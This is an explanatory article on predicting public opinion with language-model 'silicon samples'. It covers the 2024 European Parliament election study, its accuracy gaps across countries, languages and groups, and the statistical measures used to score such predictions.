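# Unequal accuracy of language models in predicting public opinion across countries, languages and social groups

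## What it means to predict public opinion with a language model

Predicting public opinion with a language model means having the model answer survey questions in place of the people whose views a researcher wants to know. A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, which words tend to follow which. The researcher gives the model a persona, which is a description of a person, along with a survey question, records the answer, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of personas. The answers together form a synthetic sample, or silicon sample, and the researcher uses the share of each answer in it to estimate that answer's share in the population.

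Measuring the estimate's accuracy requires a human benchmark, meaning real survey answers or an election result. The same model and procedure can produce a small error for one population and a large error for another. This difference is an accuracy gap. *United in Diversity?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2024) found such gaps between countries and between languages when trying to predict the 2024 European Parliament election.

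### From a persona to an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the text so far, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where xₙ is the next token. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat".

Language models produce opinions by the same mechanism. von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues illustrate this in the slides for a 2025 webinar, also titled *United in Diversity?*, with the unfinished sentence "I voted for…". "Trump" and "Harris" are plausible continuations, but "banana" is not. Adding "I am a Republican" before the sentence makes "Trump" much more likely than "Harris". The result depends on the prompt and on what the model learned in training, and the model doesn't survey any Republicans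 to produce it.

A persona is a longer description of a person than "I am a Republican". *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) uses a single sentence to give the model an age, sex, country, level of education and social class, and to ask how such a person would answer a given question. Other researchers write the persona in the first person, so that the model continues what that person is saying. The researcher can then read off the probabilities of the permitted answers, say 0.7 for one candidate and 0.3 for the other, or draw one continuation at random according to those probabilities and record it as the answer. With random draws, the same persona can produce different answers on different runs.

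A single answer says little about a population, so researchers usually take their personas from an existing survey. For *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (2024), von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz created one persona for each respondent in a German election study of 2017, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 how each would vote, and compared the totals with what the respondents had reported. The arithmetic behind such a total is

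P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where V is a vote, B is a background (a type of person), P(B) is the share of that type in the population, and P(V | B) is the model's probability that such a person casts that vote.

Either factor can be wrong on its own. Suppose 60% of people in an invented country live in villages and 40% in towns, and the model gives a party 70% of the village vote and 30% of the town vote. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. If townspeople wrote most of the training text, the researcher can still weight the two groups correctly by taking P(B) from a census. But if the party's real support is 50% in the villages and 30% in the towns, the true total is 42%. The estimate stays at 54% however many village personas the researcher adds, because a larger synthetic sample reduces only random variation.

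### The surveys that synthetic samples imitate

A good survey starts from a probability sample, which is drawn at random so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, picks addresses at random from a list of US homes and sends them letters. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its methods, explains in the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling that nobody can volunteer. Opt-in surveys use people who sign up, often for a reward. They are cheaper and sometimes give similar results for the public as a whole, but they have produced false figures for young adults and for rare behaviours.

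Random selection lets a pollster calculate how far a result is likely to stray by chance, but it does not ensure that the people selected respond. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of 4,069 panel members (86%) responded to a June 2026 survey, which had a margin of sampling error of 1.8 percentage points. The response rate falls to 3% once Pew counts the people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pollsters correct for some of this nonresponse with weights. If young adults are 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, each young respondent counts double. This works as long as the young people who respond resemble those who do not. Like a well-chosen set of personas, weights correct the mix of groups but not the answers within a group.

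Falling response rates also make surveys expensive, because pollsters must approach more people for each answer. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. An early experiment with synthetic respondents, described below, cost $29.

The saving is worth less if a handful of interviews would have been more accurate. Ivetta and colleagues tested this with six models on 15 questions about economic life and values from the international World Values Survey, using respondents from Britain, the United States, Argentina and China. They drew small groups of real respondents at random and checked how often the group's average was closer than the synthetic average to the full survey's average. A single respondent was closer in 47.5% of cases, two respondents in 60.8%,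 16 in about 86% and 128 in 97.6%. The test covered only averages, and random samples are easier to draw from a completed survey than from a public that mostly ignores survey invitations, but an estimate that is usually less accurate than the average of 16 people is still poor.

### Where the idea came from

Lisa Argyle and colleagues, mostly political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, named the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. The paper argued that GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020, contained many biases, each matching the associations of a different human group, and that a suitable persona could elicit the biases of a given group. Critics had previously treated bias as a single property of a model.

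Argyle and colleagues called the quality that would make this possible algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within a range of human groups. They set four criteria for it. The model's answers should pass for human ones. A reader should be able to infer from an answer the persona the model was given. The answer should follow naturally from that persona. The patterns linking people's views, backgrounds and behaviour should match those in human data. They set no numerical thresholds, preferring repeated support across many groups and measures.

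In the first of three tests, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Republicans or Democrats, each from the standpoint of a real survey respondent. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human-written lists. The second test used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. The personas included race, gender, age, ideology, party identification and church attendance, and ended with a sentence for GPT-3 to complete with a candidate's name.

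| Election and Republican candidate | Average probability from GPT-3 | Share among survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, Romney | 0.391 | 0.404 |
| 2016, Trump | 0.432 | 0.477 |
| 2020, Trump | 0.472 | 0.412 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the last row was a prediction about an election that the text could not have covered. Among individual voters, the correlation between GPT-3's choice and the respondent's own was 0.90 or higher in all three years. The third test measured how strongly pairs of survey answers were associated, and the results were very close in the human data and GPT-3's output.

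The voting result is less surprising than it looks, because party identification, when included in a persona, already largely predicts how an American will vote. A simple rule that everyone votes for their own party would also score well. GPT-3 did poorly with respondents who leaned towards neither party, for whom this rule makes no prediction. Argyle and colleagues tested only US politics, and they told researchers to establish fidelity for each subject and each group before relying on a synthetic sample.

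Later work has been less encouraging, even in the United States. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) lists studies in which synthetic answers varied too little and made members of a group too alike. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), from Pew, concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

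### What people want the predictions for

How much such errors matter depends on the use. The most modest use is piloting, in which a researcher tries out question wordings on synthetic respondents before paying for human ones. Mistakes here usually do little harm, because real people answer the final questionnaire. Another use is imputation, or filling in missing answers. If a respondent skipped a question, the model can predict the reply from the person's other answers, and the researcher can test the procedure by hiding known answers and having the model predict them.

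Recht's blog post *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026) distinguishes forecasting from measurement. A forecast concerns something countable that has not happened yet, such as the number of ballots for a candidate, while a measurement concerns something that exists now, such as the share of people who hold a view. That share is much harder to determine. Some experts forecast elections without talking to voters, using economic growth and presidential approval. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic dispute is about measurement. However, his main example of good prediction is the outcome of randomised trials, which provides little evidence about whether a model can forecast a vote in Slovakia.

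The most ambitious use, replacing respondents altogether, is also the hardest to check. Election results eventually reveal a bad forecast, but when a synthetic sample replaces a survey, there may be no human answers to compare it with. Kennedy also rejects this use at Pew on principle. She thinks polls exist to let leaders hear from real people, a reason that would still apply if the models became more accurate.

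### Why American results may not transfer

Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a study of Czech voters, notes that nearly all attempts to simulate elections with language models still concern the American two-party system. In their German study, von der Heyde and colleagues offer three hypotheses about why results might be worse elsewhere. Each concerns a population's context, meaning the linguistic, national and digital circumstances that affect how well a model predicts it.

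The first hypothesis concerns the amount of text in a population's own language. If it is right, prediction error should be larger for populations with less of this text. The cited estimates put English at more than half of the content on the internet and German at less than 5%. A model may transfer knowledge between languages, but it is unclear how, or what it draws on when an English prompt asks about Germans.

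Political and social structure may also affect accuracy. A random guess at someone's vote is right half the time with two parties, but only one time in six with Germany's six. In the United States, a person's view on abortion is a good predictor of their view on taxes, but opinions are less closely linked elsewhere. Where small parties need a minimum share of the vote to enter parliament, some people vote tactically, often deciding late and without discussing it online. A model trained mostly on text about American conflicts could also reproduce those conflicts in its predictions for countries that have different ones. If this is right, error should be larger where there are more parties and where voters switch between them more often.

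The remaining hypothesis is that the digital divide distorts predictions. This divide separates people who use the internet, or write on it, from those who do not. Some people have no internet access, many who have it only read, and developers select only part of what the others write. GPT-3 relied heavily on a few sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and collections of books. Men make up 84% of English Wikipedia editors. The divide also differs between countries, so it could distort predictions more for some populations than for others, with the largest errors for people who write least.

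These explanations are hard to separate, because a country with little text in its own language may also have an unfamiliar party system and fewer people online. Choosing the right countries to compare can help. Ireland, for instance, has many parties and plenty of English text, so poor predictions there would suggest a cause other than language. The German study cannot separate the explanations, because von der Heyde and colleagues say they set out to test whether American findings transfer, not why they might fail to. They chose Germany as a middle case, better represented in training text than most countries. GPT-3.5 did not predict German voters' choices accurately and leaned towards the Greens and the Left party, so good results seem unlikely in countries with less training text.

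The populations that language models predict best are often called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the term in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) to criticise behavioural scientists who generalised about all of humanity from samples of such societies. *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, applied the idea to language models. On psychological tasks, the models' responses most resembled those of people in WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell steeply with distance from those societies (a correlation of −0.70). This is evidence of a pattern, but because the label combines wealth, schooling and politics, it doesn't show which of the three produces the pattern.

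### Why an accuracy gap is a question of inequality

Estimates of public opinion inform decisions about the people they describe, so errors in the estimates carry over into those decisions. Suppose a ministry uses synthetic samples to gauge support for a pension reform, and the estimate is off by three points in one region and by fifteen in another. People in the second region then get a policy based on views they do not hold, and without a human survey nobody may notice. In their European study, von der Heyde and colleagues warn that such biases can reinforce existing ones in research, policymaking and society. Human surveys miss people too, and synthetic samples appeal partly because they might cover groups that pollsters struggle to reach. But some of those groups probably also write little online, so the model would have the least data on the people it was supposed to help include. Researchers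 have been slow to check for such errors. *Beyond WEIRD*, which compares human and synthetic answers to policy questions, observes that earlier studies were largely not designed to test such questions or the views of people in non-WEIRD nations.

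## Building and running a prediction for 27 countries: the 2024 European Parliament election

The 2024 European Parliament election let researchers look for such errors in 27 countries at once. Citizens of every European Union member state elected the same parliament between 6 and 9 June, but they chose among national parties, under national rules and in some two dozen languages. Earlier comparisons between countries had given the model only a country's name, while studies that described individual people had each covered a single country. Von der Heyde and colleagues had language models predict the result from descriptions of about 26,000 eligible voters, and concluded that the predictions largely failed.

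### Predicting the future or the past

The team ran GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, before the vote. LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024) confirmed this three days after the vote. The timing matters because a model's training text may include the result of a past election.

*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, the Czech study mentioned above, used OpenAI models to reconstruct the 2021 Czech parliamentary election from descriptions of 3,880 survey respondents. The best models were off by about 2.5 percentage points per party, comparable to a good pre-election poll. But when GPT-4.1 was asked for the result without the respondent descriptions, it was off by only 0.5 points. The model had evidently learned the result, so the 2.5-point error is weak evidence of how well it would have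 predicted the election in advance.

Past elections have the advantage that researchers can check the model's answer for each person against a survey that asked people afterwards how they had voted. Von der Heyde and colleagues did this in their German study. For the European election, they could compare only national totals with the official results, and wrong predictions about individuals can cancel out in a total. They accepted this limitation because synthetic samples are mainly attractive for answering questions that nobody can answer yet.

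### Turning a survey respondent into a persona

The personas came from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Every spring and autumn, interviewers speak face to face with a new sample of about 1,000 people per country, according to the archive entry for the European Commission and European Parliament's *Eurobarometer 99.1 (2023)* (2025). Von der Heyde and colleagues used a later wave, Eurobarometer 99.4, and kept the 26,047 respondents who were eligible to vote. The interviews took place between 31 May and 25 June 2023, according to *Standard EB 99.4 released*, a notice from GESIS, the German archive that distributes the data.

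The interviews were therefore a year old when Europeans voted. A person's education rarely changes in a year, but their interest in politics or trust in the EU can. However, reusing an old survey is cheap, and this one asked the same questions in all 27 countries. A new survey would have been more up to date, but a pollster who is already interviewing 26,000 people can ask them how they intend to vote, which leaves little need for a model's prediction.

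The team took ten characteristics from each interview. Six were demographic: age, gender, education, occupation, social class, and whether the person lived in a city or the countryside. The other four were political attitudes: interest in politics, where the person placed themselves between left and right, views on European integration, and trust in the EU.

One of the German prompts tells the model that the year is 2024 and that it is an eligible voter living in Germany. It names nine competing parties or alliances and mentions that there are several smaller ones. It describes a 28-year-old woman with a university education who works, belongs to the upper middle class and lives in a big city. She is very interested in politics, places herself on the centre-left, wants the EU to make more decisions and tends to trust it. The prompt then asks whether she will vote and, if so, for which party.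 It instructs the model to make its best prediction and, if possible, reply with only "No" or the name of a party.

The party list supplies information that the survey and the model may lack. One of the nine German parties, the BSW, was founded in January 2024, months after the interviews and after GPT-4-Turbo's training text ended. Without the list, the model could hardly have predicted a vote for the BSW, though a name alone does not indicate what sort of person votes for a new party.

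Apart from the country and its parties, the prompt was the same everywhere. This makes the comparison fairer, because a difference in accuracy between Sweden and Slovakia cannot come from a better-written prompt for Sweden. But the same ten characteristics may predict votes well in one country and badly in another. The Czech researchers, who studied only one country, could include the respondent's region, district, size of municipality and household income in Czech crowns. Von der Heyde and colleagues suggest choosing characteristics associated with voting in each country, where the survey data allow it.

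The ten characteristics do not include the party the person usually supports. The American results showed that party identification can account for most of the accuracy in predicting a vote. The young woman in the German prompt could plausibly vote for the Greens, the Social Democrats or Volt, a small pro-European party.

### Turning answers into a national result

Asking a model for the best prediction about each person can produce a badly wrong total. For example, among 100 people who fit the same description, 40 might vote for the Greens, 20 for the Social Democrats and 10 for Volt, while 30 stay at home. The best guess about any one of them is a Green vote, because no other guess would be right more often. But if the model makes this guess for all 100, predicted turnout is 100% instead of 70%, and the Greens receive every vote instead of 57%.

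The Czech researchers avoided this by asking for probabilities instead of a single answer. For each persona, the model gave the probability of voting at all and the probability of each party if the person did vote. The researchers multiplied the two to obtain the persona's contribution to a party:

w = P(party | votes) × P(votes).

They then added up the contributions and divided each party's sum by the sum for all parties. In the example, the Greens would get 0.57 × 0.7, or about 0.4, of a vote from each of the 100 people and end up with their correct share of 57%. This method, called soft voting, is only as accurate as the model's probabilities, but it preserves the model's uncertainty about each person. In the European study, each persona counted as either a vote for one party or no vote, which may have caused some of the errors described below.

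von der Heyde and colleagues then applied the survey's weights and added up the answers by country. They compared turnout and the parties' vote shares separately with the official results. An error in these totals can come from the model's answers or from the personas. People who agree to a long interview, for example, are probably more likely to vote than people who refuse.

### How far off the predictions were

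GPT-4-Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%. The actual average was 49%, and actual turnout varied more between countries than the predictions did.

People also overstate their own turnout. In the autumn of 2023, 68% of Europeans said they would be likely to vote if the election were a week away, according to the European Parliament's *Survey shows Europeans value EU membership and interested in European elections*. A pollster who believed every respondent would have overestimated turnout by about 19 points, while the model overestimated it by 34. This comparison is rough because the survey figure is for the EU as a whole, while the actual and predicted turnout figures are averages across countries.

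The model predicted party results no better, identifying the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries. On average it ranked only 8% of parties correctly, and in at least half of the countries it ranked none correctly. Average errors in vote share ranged from 7 to 15 percentage points. In a country with nine parties, even an average error of 7 points means that the model assigned almost a third of all votes to the wrong party. Chance alone cannot explain errors this large, because with 1,000 people per country, random variation in who takes part would usually move a party's share by no more than about three points.

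Errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. LMU Munich reported that the model underestimated support for right-wing extremists in Germany. A possible reason is that language models themselves lean left. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025), models asked to vote leaned left in European elections, as they had in American ones. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) reports chatbots' recommendation scores for parties in the 2024 European election. Among the Austrian parties, the Greens scored highest, at 8.6, and the far-right Freedom Party, which won the most votes in the actual election, scored lowest, at 3.2.

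A model whose own answers favor the Greens won't necessarily overestimate their vote when it is prompted to answer as a 60-year-old farmer, so these studies make a political lean a plausible cause of the errors but don't prove it. Party size is another possible cause. A model can underestimate a party with 5% of the vote by at most 5 points, but a party with 30% by as much as 30. Green and far-left parties are small in most EU countries, so the errors for them would tend to be smaller even if the model had no political lean.

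The predictions of both turnout and vote shares were also more accurate for Western countries with widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. Turnout predictions were most accurate where turnout was high. Whether a country makes voting compulsory did not affect the model's predictions, although this is one of the simplest facts to estimate turnout from.

### Changing the language, the persona and the model

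The team used English prompts for all 27 countries. For Germany, France, Poland, Sweden and Slovakia, it also wrote prompts in the national language. The sixth country in this language comparison was Ireland, where English is already the main language.

Translating the prompts from English into the national languages made turnout predictions worse, except in Poland, where they were bad in both languages. The effect on vote share predictions was mixed, with English working better for Germany and Sweden and slightly worse for France and Poland. Translation therefore did not fix the predictions for the countries with the largest errors, although researchers might expect a prompt in Polish, for example, to bring out more of what the model has learned from Polish text.

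The team also removed the four political attitudes, leaving only the demographic description. This made predictions of turnout and vote shares even worse, whatever the language of the prompt. The errors in vote shares also varied less, which von der Heyde and colleagues take as a possible sign that the predictions were now systematically off.

This result limits the practical value of the method. Censuses and official registers record a population's age and education, often for small areas, but not its political attitudes. Researchers need surveys to measure those attitudes, so good personas are hardest to build for the populations that surveys rarely reach. The lead author's later dissertation found that using models without customisation to predict public opinion appears infeasible, in terms of both accuracy and efficiency, according to *Lorenz-von-Stein Award for Dr. Leah von der Heyde*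 from the Mannheim research centre MZES.

To test whether the failures were specific to GPT-4-Turbo, the team repeated the task with two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. Llama 3.1 was released in July 2024, so its predictions must have been made after the election, although its training text ended before the vote.

Llama showed much the same pattern. It overestimated turnout even more, again with the largest errors in Eastern European and Slavic-language countries, but its errors in vote shares were smaller. Prompts in national languages and prompts without attitudes both made its predictions less accurate. More of its predictions were also missing. Mistral 7B could not do the task. It tended to produce statements that the answer was difficult to give with certainty, and many of its replies broke off before any party name appeared.

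Missing predictions can distort a total, just as survey refusals can. If a model declines to answer mainly for personas whose votes are hard to guess, the remaining personas will make the electorate look more predictable than it is.

### What the gap between countries can and cannot show

In the prompt experiment, the team translated the German prompts but kept the people, parties and election the same, so the change in language is the most likely cause of the change in accuracy. The comparison of countries shows an accuracy gap but does not isolate its cause, because countries differ in many ways at once.

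Differences in turnout are one alternative explanation for the regional gap in the accuracy of turnout predictions. If a model predicts 83% everywhere, its error is 3 points in a country where 80% of people vote and 53 points where 30% do, even if it was trained on equal amounts of text about both. Turnout in European elections tends to be lower in Eastern Europe, so this probably explains some of the gap. Users in low-turnout countries still get worse estimates, but more training text in Slovak might do little to correct them.

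Average errors in vote share are hard to compare between countries with different numbers of parties. If a model assigns 20% of all votes to the wrong party, the average error per party is 10 points with four parties and 4 points with ten. Predictions for a country with many parties can therefore look accurate when they are not, even though individual votes there are harder to guess.

The age of the survey may matter more in some countries than in others. All the interviews took place in mid-2023, but Poland and Slovakia both held national elections and changed governments later that year. Their voters had more reason to change their minds before June 2024 than voters in a country where little had happened. Von der Heyde and colleagues list electoral volatility (how readily voters switch parties), electoral thresholds, fragmented party systems and tactical voting among the factors that a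 better forecast should consider.

Language is particularly hard to separate from region. Six EU countries have a Slavic official language: Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. All six had communist governments until around 1990, and no Western member state has a Slavic official language. Comparing the six with Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania would be more informative, because those countries share much of this history but not the language family. If a shortage of text were the main cause, the predictions should also be better for Poland, which has tens of millions of Polish speakers, than for Latvia or Estonia.

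The Czech study used prompts in a Slavic language and had a small error, which shows that a model can produce accurate vote shares for a Slavic-speaking country. But the study covered a past election, and it also used soft voting and a persona designed for Czech voters. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, avoided several of these complications by predicting attitudes instead of votes. They built personas from a Eurobarometer survey of April and May 2024 and asked four models what each respondent thought about artificial intelligence. The survey covered all 27 countries, and the analysis included people aged 18 to 65 who had not retired. Turnout and party systems played no direct part, and opinions had no time to change because the personas and the human answers came from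 the same interviews.

The researchers then calculated the average answer in each country and correlated the models' averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the differences between countries followed the human pattern exactly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation to it.

| Model | General views of AI | AI's effects on work | Specific uses of AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
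| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Even without the complications of an election, the models reproduced the differences between countries only in part, and how well they did so depended heavily on the model and the topic. The averages can also be wrong when the correlation is high. For example, on specific uses of AI at work, Claude's answers were on average 0.26 points too negative on a scale from 1 to 4. A single correlation for all 27 countries also does not show whether those with Slavic languages again had the largest errors.

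### Newer models and a narrower task

GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B date from 2024 or earlier, and their error rates may not hold for current models. The studies with newer models have set them easier or different tasks. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict individual votes in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and about 85% of the predictions were correct. But these elections were long past, and the study excluded non-voters and third-party voters. The model therefore did not have to estimate turnout or choose among many parties, the two tasks at which the European predictions failed.

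Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, covers more countries than the election study, about 40, but asks less of the model. It does not have to work out what a country thinks. It receives the national result for a question and predicts how one group, such as women or people under 30, departs from it. If 60% of a country supports a policy, the model starts from 60% for the under-30s and adjusts the figure up or down. Formally, the prediction is

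p̂ = F(g, q, p₀),

where g is the group, q the question and p₀ the national distribution of answers. Imam designed F to return p₀ unchanged when the model has no adjustment to make.

To teach an open-weight language model these adjustments, Imam trained it on more than 12 million published results for population groups. He measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real result. On 278 questions kept out of the training data, the model's error was 4.5%. Giving every group the national figure produced an error of 5.6%, or about one more wrong answer in a hundred. A statistical model that added each group's usual difference from the national figure had an error of 5.1%.

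Imam also compared his model with two of Anthropic's recent general models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which received the same national figures. On opinion surveys of a kind his model had seen in training, it correctly predicted in which direction a group differed from the national figure 84% of the time. The Claude models scored between 79% and 83%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the statistical model scored 77%. On questions with wording new to his model, the Claude models were more accurate, with errors of 3.7% and 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for his model.

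An old survey could be even more accurate than the trained model. Imam's model had an error of 4.6% on a set of mostly familiar questions that pollsters had asked after the underlying language model was released. Assuming that a group's last known difference from the national figure had not changed gave an error of 4.1%.

These errors are far smaller than those in the election study, but most of the accuracy comes from the national figure. In another test, Imam had the model predict passengers' responses to the closure of a metro line. When he supplied a conventional estimate as the starting point, 11.8% of the simulated passengers changed their behaviour. Without one, 45% did, and their answers barely depended on the length of the delay. The closure has not happened, so nobody can check either figure yet, but the difference shows how much the model's predictions depend on the starting point.

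This could be useful in a country with good national surveys but little information about smaller groups. It offers less to a country without such surveys, where researchers lack the national figure itself. Imam's main results also combine all countries, so an average error of 4.5% could hide much larger errors in some of them. Others cannot calculate the errors for each country because Imam, who founded the company that develops a commercial platform from the model, has not released the model or named the surveys behind it.

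Repeating the 2024 prediction with newer models would not reliably show how much they have improved, because their training text may include the result. A comparable test needs an election that has not happened yet. Some of the 27 countries hold national elections each year, but the next European Parliament election, when all of them vote, is due in 2029.

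## Scoring a prediction so that populations can be compared

The studies described so far report their errors in different units, so their results are not comparable. Von der Heyde and colleagues counted points per party, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues correlated country averages, and Imam measured the share of answers that would have to move. The choice of measure can also change which population a model appears to predict less accurately. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared four open-weight models with World Values Survey answers from several countries. Its conclusions changed with the prompt, the method of drawing answers from the model and the measure of similarity.

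### Comparing two sets of shares

Suppose a survey asks people in two invented countries which party they support, and a model predicts the results.

| Support in % | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Party 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, survey | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | – |
| Country A, model | 35 | 33 | 22 | 10 | – |
| Country B, survey | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Country B, model | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

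The most common measure is the mean absolute difference in shares,

D = (1/K) × Σ |mₖ − hₖ|,

where K is the number of possible answers, hₖ is the share of humans who gave answer k, and mₖ is the model's share. The differences in Country A are 5, 3, 2 and 0 points, which average 2.5. In Country B they are 20, 0, 5, 5 and 10, which average 8.

An alternative is to halve the sum of the differences instead of averaging them:

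T = ½ × Σ |mₖ − hₖ|.

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is the smallest share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two distributions identical, which is 5% in Country A and 20% in Country B. The sum is halved because each misplaced answer appears in it twice, as a surplus for one party and a shortfall for another.

Since D = 2T/K, the mean difference shrinks as the number of parties grows, which makes predictions for fragmented party systems look more accurate. If eleven parties with no support joined Country B's ballot, D would fall from 8 points to 2.5, the same as in Country A, but T would stay at 20%. T can also miss errors, because merging small parties into "other" hides any errors among them.

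Neither measure shows whether the model identified the most popular answer. In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) had a model answer American survey questions. 57% of people said they restrict how much sugar they eat, but only 34% of the synthetic respondents did, so the model placed 23% of the answers wrongly and got the majority view wrong. On a question about spending on big cities, it placed 41% wrongly but ranked all three options in the right order of popularity. The second prediction would be more useful to a government that wants to know which policy is most popular, despite its larger error.

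When the answers form a scale, the size of a mistake matters as well. The Wasserstein-1 distance takes this into account. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) uses this formula for a five-point scale:

W₁ = Σ |Fₕ(k) − Fₘ(k)|,

where F(k) is the share of people, or of synthetic respondents, who chose answer k or a lower one. The result is the average number of steps that answers would have to move. If everyone strongly agrees with a statement and the model has everyone merely agree, W₁ is 1. If the model has everyone strongly disagree on a four-point scale, W₁ is 3, while T is 100% in both cases. But the measure makes sense only if the distances between answers mean something, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out. There is no fixed number of steps between the Greens and the Social Democrats.

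The same work cautions against the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ hₖ × log(hₖ/mₖ), because swapping the two distributions changes the result. In Country B the divergence is infinite, because the model assigns a 0% share to a party that 10% of people support. If the human and model shares are swapped, the divergence is 0.17.

### Comparing averages and diversity

Many studies reduce each question to an average answer. An error of one point is small on a scale from 0 to 10 but large on a scale from 1 to 4, so researchers divide by the length of the scale. The normalised mean error over J questions is

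E = (1/J) × Σ |m̄ⱼ − h̄ⱼ| / (Uⱼ − Lⱼ),

where m̄ⱼ and h̄ⱼ are the model's and the humans' average answers to question j, and Uⱼ and Lⱼ are the top and bottom of its scale. The one-point error becomes 0.1 on the longer scale and 0.33 on the shorter one.

A model can predict a population's average answer correctly and still miss the disagreement within it. If half of a population answers 0 and the other half 10, a model that answers 5 for everyone has no error in the average. The spread ratio, σₘ/σₕ, is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, and in this example it is 0. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model keeps half of the spread, or a quarter of the variance. The ratio does not measure whether the answers are centred correctly, and a model that answers at random can score close to 1.

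A low ratio can also have an innocent explanation. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, points out that if a persona X does not fully determine a person's answer Y, the best guesses vary less than the real answers:

Var(E[Y | X]) ≤ Var(Y).

A perfect predictor that gave one best guess for each of the roughly 60-word personas in that study would have an average spread ratio of only about 0.31. A ratio of 1 is a reasonable target for a model that draws answers at random from the right probabilities, but not for one that gives its best guess. The attainable ratio also differs between countries, because class or religion predicts opinions better in some than in others.

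Treating the columns of the first table as steps on an answer scale, instead of parties, gives these scores for the two countries:

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference in shares | 2.5 points | 8 points |
| Share placed wrongly | 5% | 20% |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.07 steps | 0.65 steps |
| Normalised mean error | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Spread ratio | 0.98 | 0.77 |

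Predictions for Country B are worse on every row, but their error is about three times as large by the first measure and about nine times as large by the third.

### Predicting individual people

All of these scores would stay the same if the model gave the right answers to the wrong people. Individual accuracy requires a comparison person by person, and the simplest measure is exact-match accuracy,

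Acc = (1/N) × Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ],

where ŷᵢ is the predicted answer of person i, yᵢ is the real one, and the bracketed term is 1 if they match and 0 if not. It treats a near miss like a complete miss, and it tends to be lower for questions with more options.

It also rewards a model for ignoring minorities. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, give a short proof. Let pₖ be the share of people who hold view k, with p₁ the largest, and let qₖ be the probability that the model answers k for a person about whom it knows nothing. Its expected accuracy is

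Σ pₖqₖ ≤ p₁ × Σ qₖ = p₁,

and it reaches this maximum by always giving the commonest answer. If 70% of a group supports a law, a model that always answers "support" is right 70% of the time. A model that answers "support" for a random 70% of people reproduces the group's opinion exactly but is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A researcher who picks the model with the highest accuracy may therefore pick the one that erases the minority.

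The correlation among individuals within a country avoids this problem. For one question, it is

r = Σ (mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ (hᵢ − h̄)²],

where mᵢ and hᵢ are the model's answer and the real answer for person i. It is positive if the model tends to give higher answers for the people who really gave higher ones. A model that answers the same for everyone gets no score at all, because the denominator is zero. The correlation ignores whether the answers are too high or too low overall, so it complements the normalised error.

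### Ranking countries

The same formula, applied to countries instead of people, gives the correlation between country averages that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used. This correlation can be high even when every average is wrong. If the human averages in three countries are 2, 5 and 8 and the model's are 5, 5.5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's averages are off by 3, 0.5 and 2 points.

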